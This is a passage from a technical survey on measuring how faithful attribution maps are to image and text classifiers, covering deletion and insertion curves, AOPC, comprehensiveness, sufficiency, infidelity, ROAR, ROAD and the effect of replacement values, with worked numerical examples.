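*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this the single-reference value function. $v(N)$ is the output for the intact input, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output when every feature is removed. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features that the map ranks highest. Some features may have the same score, as all the pixels in a LIME segment do, so the evaluator needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

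### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

Bach and colleagues called their procedure *pixel flipping*. They rescaled the digits so that white was −1 and black was 1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. In their worked examples they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time, highest scores first, until the network predicted a different digit. As a control, they flipped the pixels with scores closest to zero first, and the output for the true digit fell much more slowly.

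This works well for digits because almost every pixel is either black or white, but a pixel in a photograph has no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues pointed out that a grey box would hide a flower but do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to photographs under the name *region perturbation*. They ranked small square regions $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ instead of single pixels, and destroyed them one after another:

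$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

Here $g$ replaces every pixel in the region with a random value. The score is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), which is the average fall in output over all steps, including step zero:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better because it means the output fell early and far.

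Samek and colleagues overwrote the first 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of an image, and stopped there because they cared only about the order of the important regions. They used random replacement values because they reasoned that a region is highly relevant if overwriting it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the output. They repeated each run ten times to average out the randomness.

They also scored a random order of regions as a check, because destroying any part of an image tends to lower the output. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three sets of photographs in the study, though its inventors helped run the comparison.

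### Deletion and insertion

The pair of metrics now in wide use comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. *Deletion* removes pixels from the image in the order given by the map, and the score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better. *Insertion* starts from an image without the pixels and restores them in the same order, so a higher area is better. With one feature per step, and the mean over steps in place of the area, the formulas are

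$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(N \setminus S_k) \qquad\qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(S_k)$$

The trapezium rule, the usual way to compute an area, gives the two end points half weight. This changes the scores but not the ranking of maps for one image, because every complete curve for that image has the same end points. If deletion and AOPC use the same steps and replacement values, AOPC equals the original output minus the mean of the deletion curve, so AOPC rises exactly when that mean falls.

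Petsiuk and colleagues designed both metrics so that, unlike a hand-drawn box, they would not penalise a faithful map for marking the background.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* carries both metrics over to models that locate objects as well as naming them. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with a measure of how similar the detection on the altered image is to the original one. It also describes insertion as symmetric to deletion. That is true in a precise sense, provided that both use the same replacement value. Suppose an evaluator has deleted the top $k$ features. The features that remain are the bottom $n-k$, and these are exactly the features that the evaluator would have restored after $n-k$ steps of insertion in reverse order. So the deletion curve for a ranking, read backwards, is the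 insertion curve for the reversed ranking, and the two scores are equal:

$$\text{deletion}(\text{order}) = \text{insertion}(\text{reversed order})$$

The original versions of the metrics don't satisfy this identity, because Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values for the two. They set pixels to a constant for deletion, but for insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpened it piece by piece. They chose a blur for insertion because restoring pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and a classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring avoids most of these edges, but it doesn't suit deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They also mentioned that starting from a blur gave every method a higher insertion score.

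### Three features, six orders

A model with three features is small enough to score every possible ranking. Suppose its outputs are as follows.

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 |

Take the ranking 2-1-3. Deletion starts with all the features present and an output of 1.0. Removing feature 2 leaves 1 and 3, with an output of 0.7. Removing feature 1 leaves only 3, with an output of 0.2, and removing 3 leaves 0. The mean of 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 is 0.475. Insertion in the same order gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.550. The same calculation for all six rankings gives:

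| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 0.525 | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.575 |
| 1-3-2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.600 | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.575 |
| 2-1-3 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | **0.475** | 0, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.550 |
| 2-3-1 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.575 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | **0.600** |
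| 3-1-2 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.550 | 0, 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.475 |
| 3-2-1 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.575 | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.525 |

The best ranking on deletion, 2-1-3, comes only fourth on insertion, and the best on insertion, 2-3-1, is tied for second worst on deletion. Both metrics use the same model, input and replacement value, and the outputs have no noise.

The conflict arises because the features interact. Features 2 and 3 reinforce each other: their separate outputs add up to 0.7, but together they give 0.9. Features 1 and 2 overlap, since their separate outputs add up to 1.1 but together they give only 0.7. A good deletion order breaks up the pair of 2 and 3 early. Once feature 2 is gone, most of the remaining output depends on feature 1, so feature 1 should go next. A good insertion order completes that pair as soon as possible. Feature 1 then adds only 0.1, so it should come last.

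Without interaction there would be no conflict. Suppose each feature $i$ adds a fixed amount $c_i$ to the output, whatever else is present. Removing a set of features then lowers the output by exactly as much as adding the same set to an empty input raises it:

$$v(N \setminus S) = v(N) + v(\varnothing) - v(S)$$

Averaging over the steps gives

$$\text{deletion} = v(N) + v(\varnothing) - \text{insertion}$$

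so the ranking with the lowest deletion score also has the highest insertion score. It is the ranking by $c_i$. Neural networks are a long way from this case. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually contain overlapping information, and a network may need several parts of an object together before it recognises it.

Interaction also affects what kind of map does well. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested an explainer called HSIC at several grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Deletion scores improved as the maps became sharper, and insertion scores improved as they became more spread out, which the paper attributes to spread-out maps restoring useful secondary information sooner. It recommends deletion over insertion, on the grounds that deletion starts from the real image and insertion from a black one, which is far from anything the model normally processes. There is something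 to this, because the output in a good deletion curve has usually collapsed after a few steps, while the image is still mostly intact. But a full deletion curve ends at the same black image. (Partly erased images are also out-of-distribution inputs, which is a problem for both metrics.)

Some researchers combine the two scores. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as insertion minus deletion. In the three-feature example, 2-1-3 scores highest on this measure, with 0.075, and 2-3-1 gets 0.025. If both metrics use the same replacement value, each ranking's insertion score equals the reversed ranking's deletion score, so a random ranking scores zero on average. But subtracting one score from the other doesn't resolve the conflict between the metrics. The ranking 1-2-3 isn't the best on either metric, yet it gets 0.050, twice as much as 2-3-1.

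### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, evaluators usually delete words outright, so the altered input is shorter than the original. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their predictions, defined two metrics for a *rationale* $R$, the set of words that the explanation selects. Both use the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

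$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything *except* the rationale, so lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite. Either score can be negative. A negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text.

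An attribution map gives every word a score, so the evaluator has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first set this number to the average length of the rationales that people had marked in each dataset. This brings an assumption about human explanations into a metric meant to be about the model. To avoid that assumption, they also offered a version that averages the score over cutoffs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They named this version AOPC, after the metric of Samek and colleagues.

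Their results show why it helps to report a random ranking alongside the others. On film reviews, LIME was clearly better than random rankings on both comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.058) and sufficiency (0.093 against 0.330, where lower is better). On a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, gradient maps were better than random rankings on comprehensiveness (0.124 against 0.072) but not on sufficiency (0.226 against 0.224).

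DeYoung and colleagues didn't claim that these were the best possible metrics. They described the measurement of faithfulness as an open question.

### Rankings and values

All the metrics so far use only the order of the scores. Cubing every score in a map, which changed its mass accuracy, has no effect on deletion, insertion or AOPC. A map that gives three features scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04. Testing whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful requires other metrics.

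The simplest is *single deletion*, also called leave-one-out. The evaluator removes one feature, records the fall in output, puts the feature back and moves on to the next:

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The metric's score is the correlation between these falls and the values in the map. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, while an ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the values themselves. In the three-feature example, the falls are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so feature 1 ranks as the least important, even though it gives the highest output of any feature on its own.

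*Faithfulness correlation*, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed, removes several features at a time. The evaluator draws random subsets $S$ of a fixed size and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the scores $a_i$ over the subset:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(v(N) - v(N \setminus S),\ \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)$$

The size of the subsets can change the correlation a great deal. The Shapley values for the example are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, and the correlation for this map is −0.19 with subsets of one feature and 0.84 with subsets of two. Three data points are far too few for a meaningful correlation, and a real evaluation would use many more subsets. But the two sizes do measure different things, because removing one feature at a time misses what happens when overlapping features are removed together.

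*Infidelity* is stricter, because it uses the scale of the scores as well as their pattern. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed it. The evaluator draws a random change $I$ to the input, uses the map to predict how much the output will fall, and squares the error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i a_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

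Lower infidelity is better. Unlike a correlation, infidelity generally changes when every score is doubled. In the formula, $a_i$ is the effect per unit of change in the input. Integrated Gradients scores are already multiplied by the distance from the reference input, so an evaluator has to divide them by that distance before computing infidelity.

If each feature in the example has the value 1 when present and 0 when removed, the two kinds of score coincide. When $I$ removes one feature at random, the map (0.1, 0.3, 0.3) has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley map has 0.025. When $I$ removes all three features at once, the Shapley map has an infidelity of zero, because its scores add up to 1.0, and the map (0.1, 0.3, 0.3) has 0.09. Which map has zero infidelity therefore depends on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that many existing explainers minimise infidelity,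 each for a different kind of perturbation.

The *minimal deletion set* is the smallest set of features whose removal changes the predicted class. Finding it exactly can mean searching through a huge number of subsets, so evaluators usually follow the map's ranking and count how many features they have to remove:

$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{the predicted class changes after removing } S_k\}$$

If the model in the example predicts the class whenever its output is at least 0.5, the rankings 1-2-3 and 2-1-3 change the prediction after two removals, and the other four change it only after all three. Counting removals until the prediction changes is easy to understand but crude, since it uses only the point where the curve crosses the threshold.

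| Metric | What the evaluator does | What it uses from the map | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | Removes top features in turn, averages the fall in output | Ranking | Higher |
| Deletion | Removes top features in turn, averages the output | Ranking | Lower |
| Insertion | Restores top features in turn, averages the output | Ranking | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the top set | Membership of the top set | Higher |
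| Sufficiency | Keeps only the top set | Membership of the top set | Lower |
| Minimal deletion set | Removes top features until the prediction changes | Ranking | Lower |
| Single deletion | Removes each feature alone, correlates falls with scores | Ranking or values | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | Removes random subsets, correlates falls with summed scores | Values, up to scale | Higher |
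| Infidelity | Makes random changes, compares predicted and actual falls | Values and their scale | Lower |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how far these metrics can diverge, using a model that has four features and outputs 20 for the intact input. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A map with exactly those scores has an infidelity of zero under single removals, which is the best possible score. Removing its top two features, 1 and 2, lowers the output by 14. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, because each can largely substitute for the other when only one is missing. A map that ranks 3 and 4 at the top therefore has better comprehensiveness and, in this example, better sufficiency, although its infidelity is 28.

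Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors, because a map can be read as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that matter, and each metric tests one of these readings. This seems right for the difference between infidelity and comprehensiveness, but it is less clear that it covers every metric setting. Replacing removed inputs with grey instead of black can change the score for the same reading of the same map, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such a choice is part of what the map means or just a detail of measurement.

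### What a score costs

Perturbation metrics take a lot of compute because each step requires another run of the model. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if an evaluator removes $B$ pixels per step, a full deletion curve takes $\lceil 50{,}176/B \rceil + 1$ runs, including the one on the intact image.

| Pixels per step | Share of the image | Runs per map | Runs for 1,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
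| 1 | 0.002% | 50,177 | 50.2 million |
| 112 | 0.2% | 449 | 449,000 |
| 224 | 0.4% | 225 | 225,000 |
| 502 | 1% | 101 | 101,000 |
| 5,018 | 10% | 11 | 11,000 |

Adding an insertion curve roughly doubles the computation. Larger steps save time, but the order of pixels within a step no longer affects the score. In the three-feature example, removing two features in the first step would give the orders 1-2-3 and 2-1-3 the same score, although they score 0.525 and 0.475 when features are removed one at a time.

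Random replacement values multiply the computation required. With 100 steps and ten repeats, Samek and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs per map. Two sets of experiments, each on 5,040 images, took them roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

Scoring a map can therefore take far more computation than making it. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while a deletion curve at 224 pixels per step takes 225 forward passes. RISE is an exception, since Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masked images to make each map for one network and 8,000 for another. For text, the averaged version of comprehensiveness needs only six runs, one for the intact text and one for each of the five cut-offs.

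The metrics also differ in how many model runs they need to compare many maps of the same image. Deletion and insertion need new runs for every new ranking, so scoring 100 explainer settings on 1,000 images at 225 runs per map takes 22.5 million runs. In single deletion, faithfulness correlation and infidelity, the choice of which features to remove doesn't depend on the map, so an evaluator can record the model's outputs once per image and use them to score any number of maps.

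## Does removing inputs measure importance, or the model's reaction to damaged inputs?

Perturbation metrics assume that when a model's output falls after inputs are removed, it falls because the model has lost information. But a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and the output may fall simply because the image is out of distribution. An evaluator can't tell from the drop alone which of these caused it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

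The strangeness of a damaged image probably lowers the output by different amounts for different maps, which could distort comparisons between them. Gradient maps tend to scatter their high scores over isolated pixels, while Grad-CAM produces compact blobs. Removing the same number of highest-scoring pixels therefore leaves the photograph speckled in the first case and with a solid hole in the second, and a network may react quite differently to the two.

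### Outputs that training never fixed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak as it stands. They point out that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the fall in output. Asking what the output would have been if erased inputs were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

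Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from its data, so people will misread a score that depends instead on the network's random initialisation or the designer's choice of architecture. They call such explanations "socially misaligned".

Suppose someone trains BERT, a widely used language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, with a sentiment dictionary as training data. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with the MASK token, a placeholder for a missing word. Each input has only one word, so the altered input is always the MASK token alone, and the importance of any word is

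$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{MASK})$$

The dictionary doesn't contain the MASK token, so the sentiment data doesn't determine $f(\text{MASK})$, which depends largely on the architecture, the training settings and the random seed. Two training runs could produce models that both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, while one gives MASK 0.50 and the other 0.90. The importance of "wonderful" would then be 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even if the two models agree on every real word.

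The example shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it usually is. Hase and colleagues infer the seed's influence from earlier findings that networks are sensitive to it even on familiar data. They don't directly measure how much explanations vary from seed to seed.

### The case for testing the model as it is

A fixed model's response has no ambiguous cause, which is also the best argument for leaving the metrics alone. In the example, the second model's output of 0.90 for the MASK token is as much a fact about that model as its output for "wonderful". Unusual inputs can also be very informative, as the shipwreck and the watermarked sports car were for Lapuschkin and colleagues. If we retrain the model before testing it, we are no longer studying the model we wanted to explain.

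This is right, but a true fact about a model may not show which pixels produced a prediction. The watermark test left an ordinary photograph, but halfway along a deletion curve half of the picture is gone, and the output may mostly reflect how the network handles large black areas. Someone who uses the curve to measure how faithful a map is to the model's handling of the *intact* input needs a reason to think that the lost information affects the output more than the black areas do.

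### Training on partly erased text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is *counterfactual training*, which adds erased inputs to the training data. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once intact and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label, so the model may be trained to answer "positive" even when the words that made a review positive are gone. They argue that, over many examples, the model learns how likely each label is given the remaining words, which is the appropriate output for an incomplete text.

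Accuracy on intact text fell slightly, by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.1.

To test whether erased text had become less strange to the models, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy, with ten training seeds per condition. They compared five ways of removing a word:

- replacing it with the MASK token
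- blocking the model's attention to it
- cutting it out, so that the text becomes shorter
- setting its internal vector to zero
- averaging the model's predictions over likely substitutes from a language model

For normally trained models, the MASK token and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the MASK token, and likely substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on erased text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, excluding substitutes, which took too much computation to generate during training. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is to the model, though, because a text with fluent substitutes may look normal but mean something else.

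The training also changed the explainers' scores, given here in percentage points for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The explainer Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction.

| Explainer | Sufficiency (lower is better), normal training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness (higher is better), normal training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
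|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

On sufficiency, Anchors scores 8 points better than LIME for the normally trained model but 4 points worse after counterfactual training. Integrated Gradients goes from far behind Anchors to almost level with it.

Scores were often worse after counterfactual training. When the researchers took the best of many random sets of words, the training lowered comprehensiveness on the question-answering dataset BoolQ from 55.8 to 31.6. They explain that when erased text is unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. A high comprehensiveness score for an ordinary model may therefore partly reflect how well the removal confuses it.

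Counterfactual training has to happen before the evaluation, so it can't help someone who must explain a model already in use. It also erases words at random, whereas an explanation method selects particular words to remove. Using real explanations in training would take up to 1,000 times as many model runs. When Hase and colleagues tried a limited version, the scores were sometimes similar to those of normal models, which suggested that the models had not become as robust.

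### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR, trains a new network for each level of damage. The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, removes the highest-scoring pixels (say the top 10%) from all of them, trains a network on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. This is repeated for larger shares of pixels and for each explainer. The more accuracy falls, the better the explainer. Each network trains only on damaged images, so the damaged test images resemble its training data.

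But ROAR tests newly trained networks, while the maps describe the original one. If every horse photograph has a copyright watermark and a classifier relies entirely on it, a faithful map marks the watermark. ROAR then removes the watermark from all the photographs and trains a new network, which learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the picture could not replace, which depends on the data and on the new network's ability to learn.

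It also judges an explainer only over a whole dataset, as Hase and colleagues note, so it can't show whether the map for one photograph is good. And it takes a lot of computation, since comparing 23 explainers at five levels of removal would mean training 115 networks, even without repeats.

The shape of the removed area causes a further problem, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, describe as class information leakage. If a map outlines a boat precisely, then removing the marked pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole. A network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise boats by their holes, so its accuracy stays high and the map's score is worse than it should be. In terms of information theory, the mask $M$ leaks information about the class $C$ when their mutual information is too large:

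$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the mask, and $H(M \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. If knowing the class doesn't make the mask easier to predict, the difference is zero and no information about the class leaks. This is rarely true of an explainer's masks, because they depend on the content of the image.

### Filling the hole

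Rong, Leemann and colleagues addressed this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced ROAD. ROAD uses *noisy linear imputation* to make the removed regions hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little random noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels at once. For example, in a single row of pixels with values 10, ?, ?, 40, each missing pixel must equal the average of the two beside it, which gives 20 and 30. This avoids the two sharp edges that a black gap would create. ROAD also avoids ROAR's retraining, so it tests the original network.

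Filling a gap from its surroundings can put back the same evidence that the removed pixels held. If the boat classifier relies on water and the evaluator removes a patch of sea, the fill will be roughly sea-coloured. Across a large gap, the fill becomes a smooth smear, which hides the outline but still doesn't look like an ordinary photograph.

*Inpainting* takes this approach further by filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model. The result can look like an undamaged photograph, but *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that inpainting can defeat the purpose of removal. In one well-known case, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the evaluator removes it, the generator paints it back in because the rest of the scene suggests snow. The classifier's output doesn't change,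 so the snow appears unimportant. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the generator may fill the gap with more snow.

In another of their examples, one explainer marked pixels at random and another marked them in a structured pattern. The generator rebuilt much the same picture from both, so both maps got the same deletion score.

Inpainting a region of an image tests what that region adds beyond what can be inferred from its surroundings. That is worth measuring, but the result depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Hase and colleagues tested the equivalent for text, replacing words with likely substitutes, and it also did badly.

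### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues avoid much of this by damaging the images less. Their *in-domain single-deletion score* applies single deletion to patches, after fine-tuning the network on training images, half of them intact and half with one randomly chosen patch of a 4 × 4 grid set to zero. On each test image, they remove the 16 patches one at a time and record the fall in the *logit* (the class score before the network converts it to a probability). The score is the rank correlation between these falls and the map's total attribution in each patch, averaged over all test images.

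Each test compares an intact image with a copy missing one patch, with intact and patched images in the same proportions as in fine-tuning. The position of the missing patch is random and independent of the image and its class, so the mutual information above is exactly zero. Unlike in ROAR, the same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every explainer.

Fine-tuning changes the network slightly, so the researchers measured the change. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on intact ImageNet photographs rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. Its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. They also removed from each photograph the patch whose removal did the most harm. Accuracy on these images rose from 41.9% to 54.0% after fine-tuning, so part of the original loss was due to the strangeness of the damaged images.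 Most of the loss remained, presumably because the patch contained information the network needed.

The next table compares three scores for attribution maps of a ResNet-50. Higher is better for all three, but only the last two columns use the same scale.

| Explainer | Incremental deletion, original network | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
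| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |

Grad-CAM leads on the original network, but its single-deletion score falls by almost a third after fine-tuning. The score of Integrated Gradients with a random reference input barely changes, which moves it into first place. This is decent evidence that some of Grad-CAM's lead came from how the original network reacted to damaged inputs, although the fine-tuned network may differ in other ways too. The two single-deletion rankings are still similar, with a correlation of 0.89. SmoothGrad lowered the scores of the explainers it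 was combined with, and Hesse and colleagues note that Hooker and colleagues had found the same with ROAR.

Taking absolute values improves Integrated Gradients in the incremental-deletion column but makes it much worse in single deletion. Hesse and colleagues traced this difference to the usual practice of computing one map, for the intact photograph, and using it for the whole deletion curve. When they computed a new map after every removal, signed Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps performed best. So a map can score poorly on incremental deletion because it fails to describe heavily damaged photographs, which it was never meant to describe.

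Single deletion has a flaw too, because it underrates features that can substitute for each other, like features 3 and 4 in Shanklin and colleagues' example. This may also explain why BagNet-33 got the highest score in Hesse and colleagues' study, 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies an image by adding up evidence from small local regions, so removing one patch reveals nearly all of that patch's contribution. Hesse and colleagues also found that scores fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 to 152 layers, and concluded that deeper networks are harder to attribute correctly. Another possibility is that deeper networks combine distant patches more, which single deletion can't capture.

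The grid of 16 patches is also coarse. With 64 patches, most explainers scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart, although the ranking was similar to the one with 16 (a correlation of 0.90).

The rankings were very stable in other ways. Changing the replacement value from zero to random noise gave a rank correlation of 0.99, and changing it to a blur gave 0.96. Five fine-tuning runs with different seeds produced almost identical rankings. This is encouraging given Hase and colleagues' worry about seeds, but it doesn't fully test that worry because all five runs started from the same pre-trained network.

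### What does an empty picture look like to a network?

Without fine-tuning, the replacement value matters a lot. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50 with 11 replacement values. These included plain colours (zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median, the image's own mean), two kinds of random noise, pixels shuffled across the image or within a small area, and two methods that scramble the image's spatial frequencies. The explainers' ranking on deletion changed so much with the replacement value that they call the metric unreliable for comparing explainers.

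They show that this can happen even with a linear model. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, the input $(1, 5)$ gives an output of 8. If the evaluator removes pixels by setting them to zero, the output falls by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$. The best deletion order therefore starts with $x_2$, as Gradient × Input does. If the evaluator instead subtracts random noise that averages ½ from each removed pixel, the output falls on average by 1.5 for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$. The best order then starts with $x_1$, as the plain gradient does. In general, setting pixels to zero ranks them by $w_i x_i$, while subtracting noise ranks them by the weights $w_i$ alone.

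Picard and colleagues prove that zero favours Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, and that noise favours gradient saliency and SmoothGrad. (Their proof *adds* noise between 0 and 1, which would raise the output for positive weights and reverse the best order. Subtracting the noise, as here, repairs the slip.)

A linear model applies the same rule to every input, however unusual, so out-of-distribution inputs cannot explain why the two replacement values disagree. One measures how much the output depends on the pixel's presence and the other how much it depends on a small change, so no remedy for out-of-distribution inputs would make them agree.

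For deep networks, Picard and colleagues want a replacement value that removes information without making the image strange. They measure information removal by how much the network's logits shrink as the value replaces more of the image, since an image with no evidence for any class should produce small logits. They measure strangeness by the distance from the network's internal representation of the altered image to its nearest neighbor among the representations of the training images. A large distance means that the image is an outlier for this network, regardless of how it looks to a person.

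None of the 11 replacement values did well at both removing information and keeping images close to the training data. The ones that removed more information also pushed images further from that data. When the researchers gave the network images filled entirely with one replacement value, it confidently predicted a class for most of the values. This suggests that a plain or noisy rectangle, which may look empty to a person, still gives the network evidence for some class.

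Insertion seemed more dependable, since its ranking of explainers changed much less between replacement values on the ResNet-50. (On a vision transformer, a different type of network, it was somewhat less stable.) But Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Every insertion curve starts from a completely artificial picture, so the explainers that do best are those whose first few pixels make the network's input resemble the images it was trained on. Those pixels may be the same whichever artificial picture the evaluator starts from, in which case the stability of the ranking is no evidence that insertion measures importance.

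Combining insertion and deletion doesn't help much either. In 2024, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed *symmetric relevance gain*, which is insertion minus deletion, to make rankings consistent across replacement values. Kasmi and colleagues use the same difference. It worked in Blücher and colleagues' tests, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 explainers and 10 replacement values, the rankings still depended on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests left out the values that remove the most information.

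Their own solution is to compute a replacement image for each network. They search for a picture that makes the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds a picture from waves. The search fixes the strength of each wave, $r$, at its dataset average and changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up. Fixing the strengths keeps the picture's statistics closer to those of real photographs. The evaluator uses the same picture for every image, so it can't restore content specific to one image, such as the snow behind a husky.

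This replacement image had a better trade-off than the 11 others, but the search optimises for nearly the same things as the measurements, which makes the result less impressive. If the second-to-last layer is zero, the logits contain only the constant terms of the last layer, so information removal is close to perfect by design. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the training image with the smallest activations also bounds such a picture's distance to the nearest training image. Neither fact guarantees that a *partly* replaced photograph, half boat and half computed pattern, is normal for the network. The search also may not find the best picture, and each network gets a different one, which complicates comparisons between networks.

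These unstable rankings seem inconsistent with the correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 that Hesse and colleagues report. The most likely reason for the difference is that they fine-tuned the network on each replacement value before using it, which would mean that the strangeness of the altered inputs causes much of the instability in practice. But they also removed only one patch at a time, so the difference could instead come from the amount of damage. Repeating their comparison of replacement values without fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

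### How much text is left?

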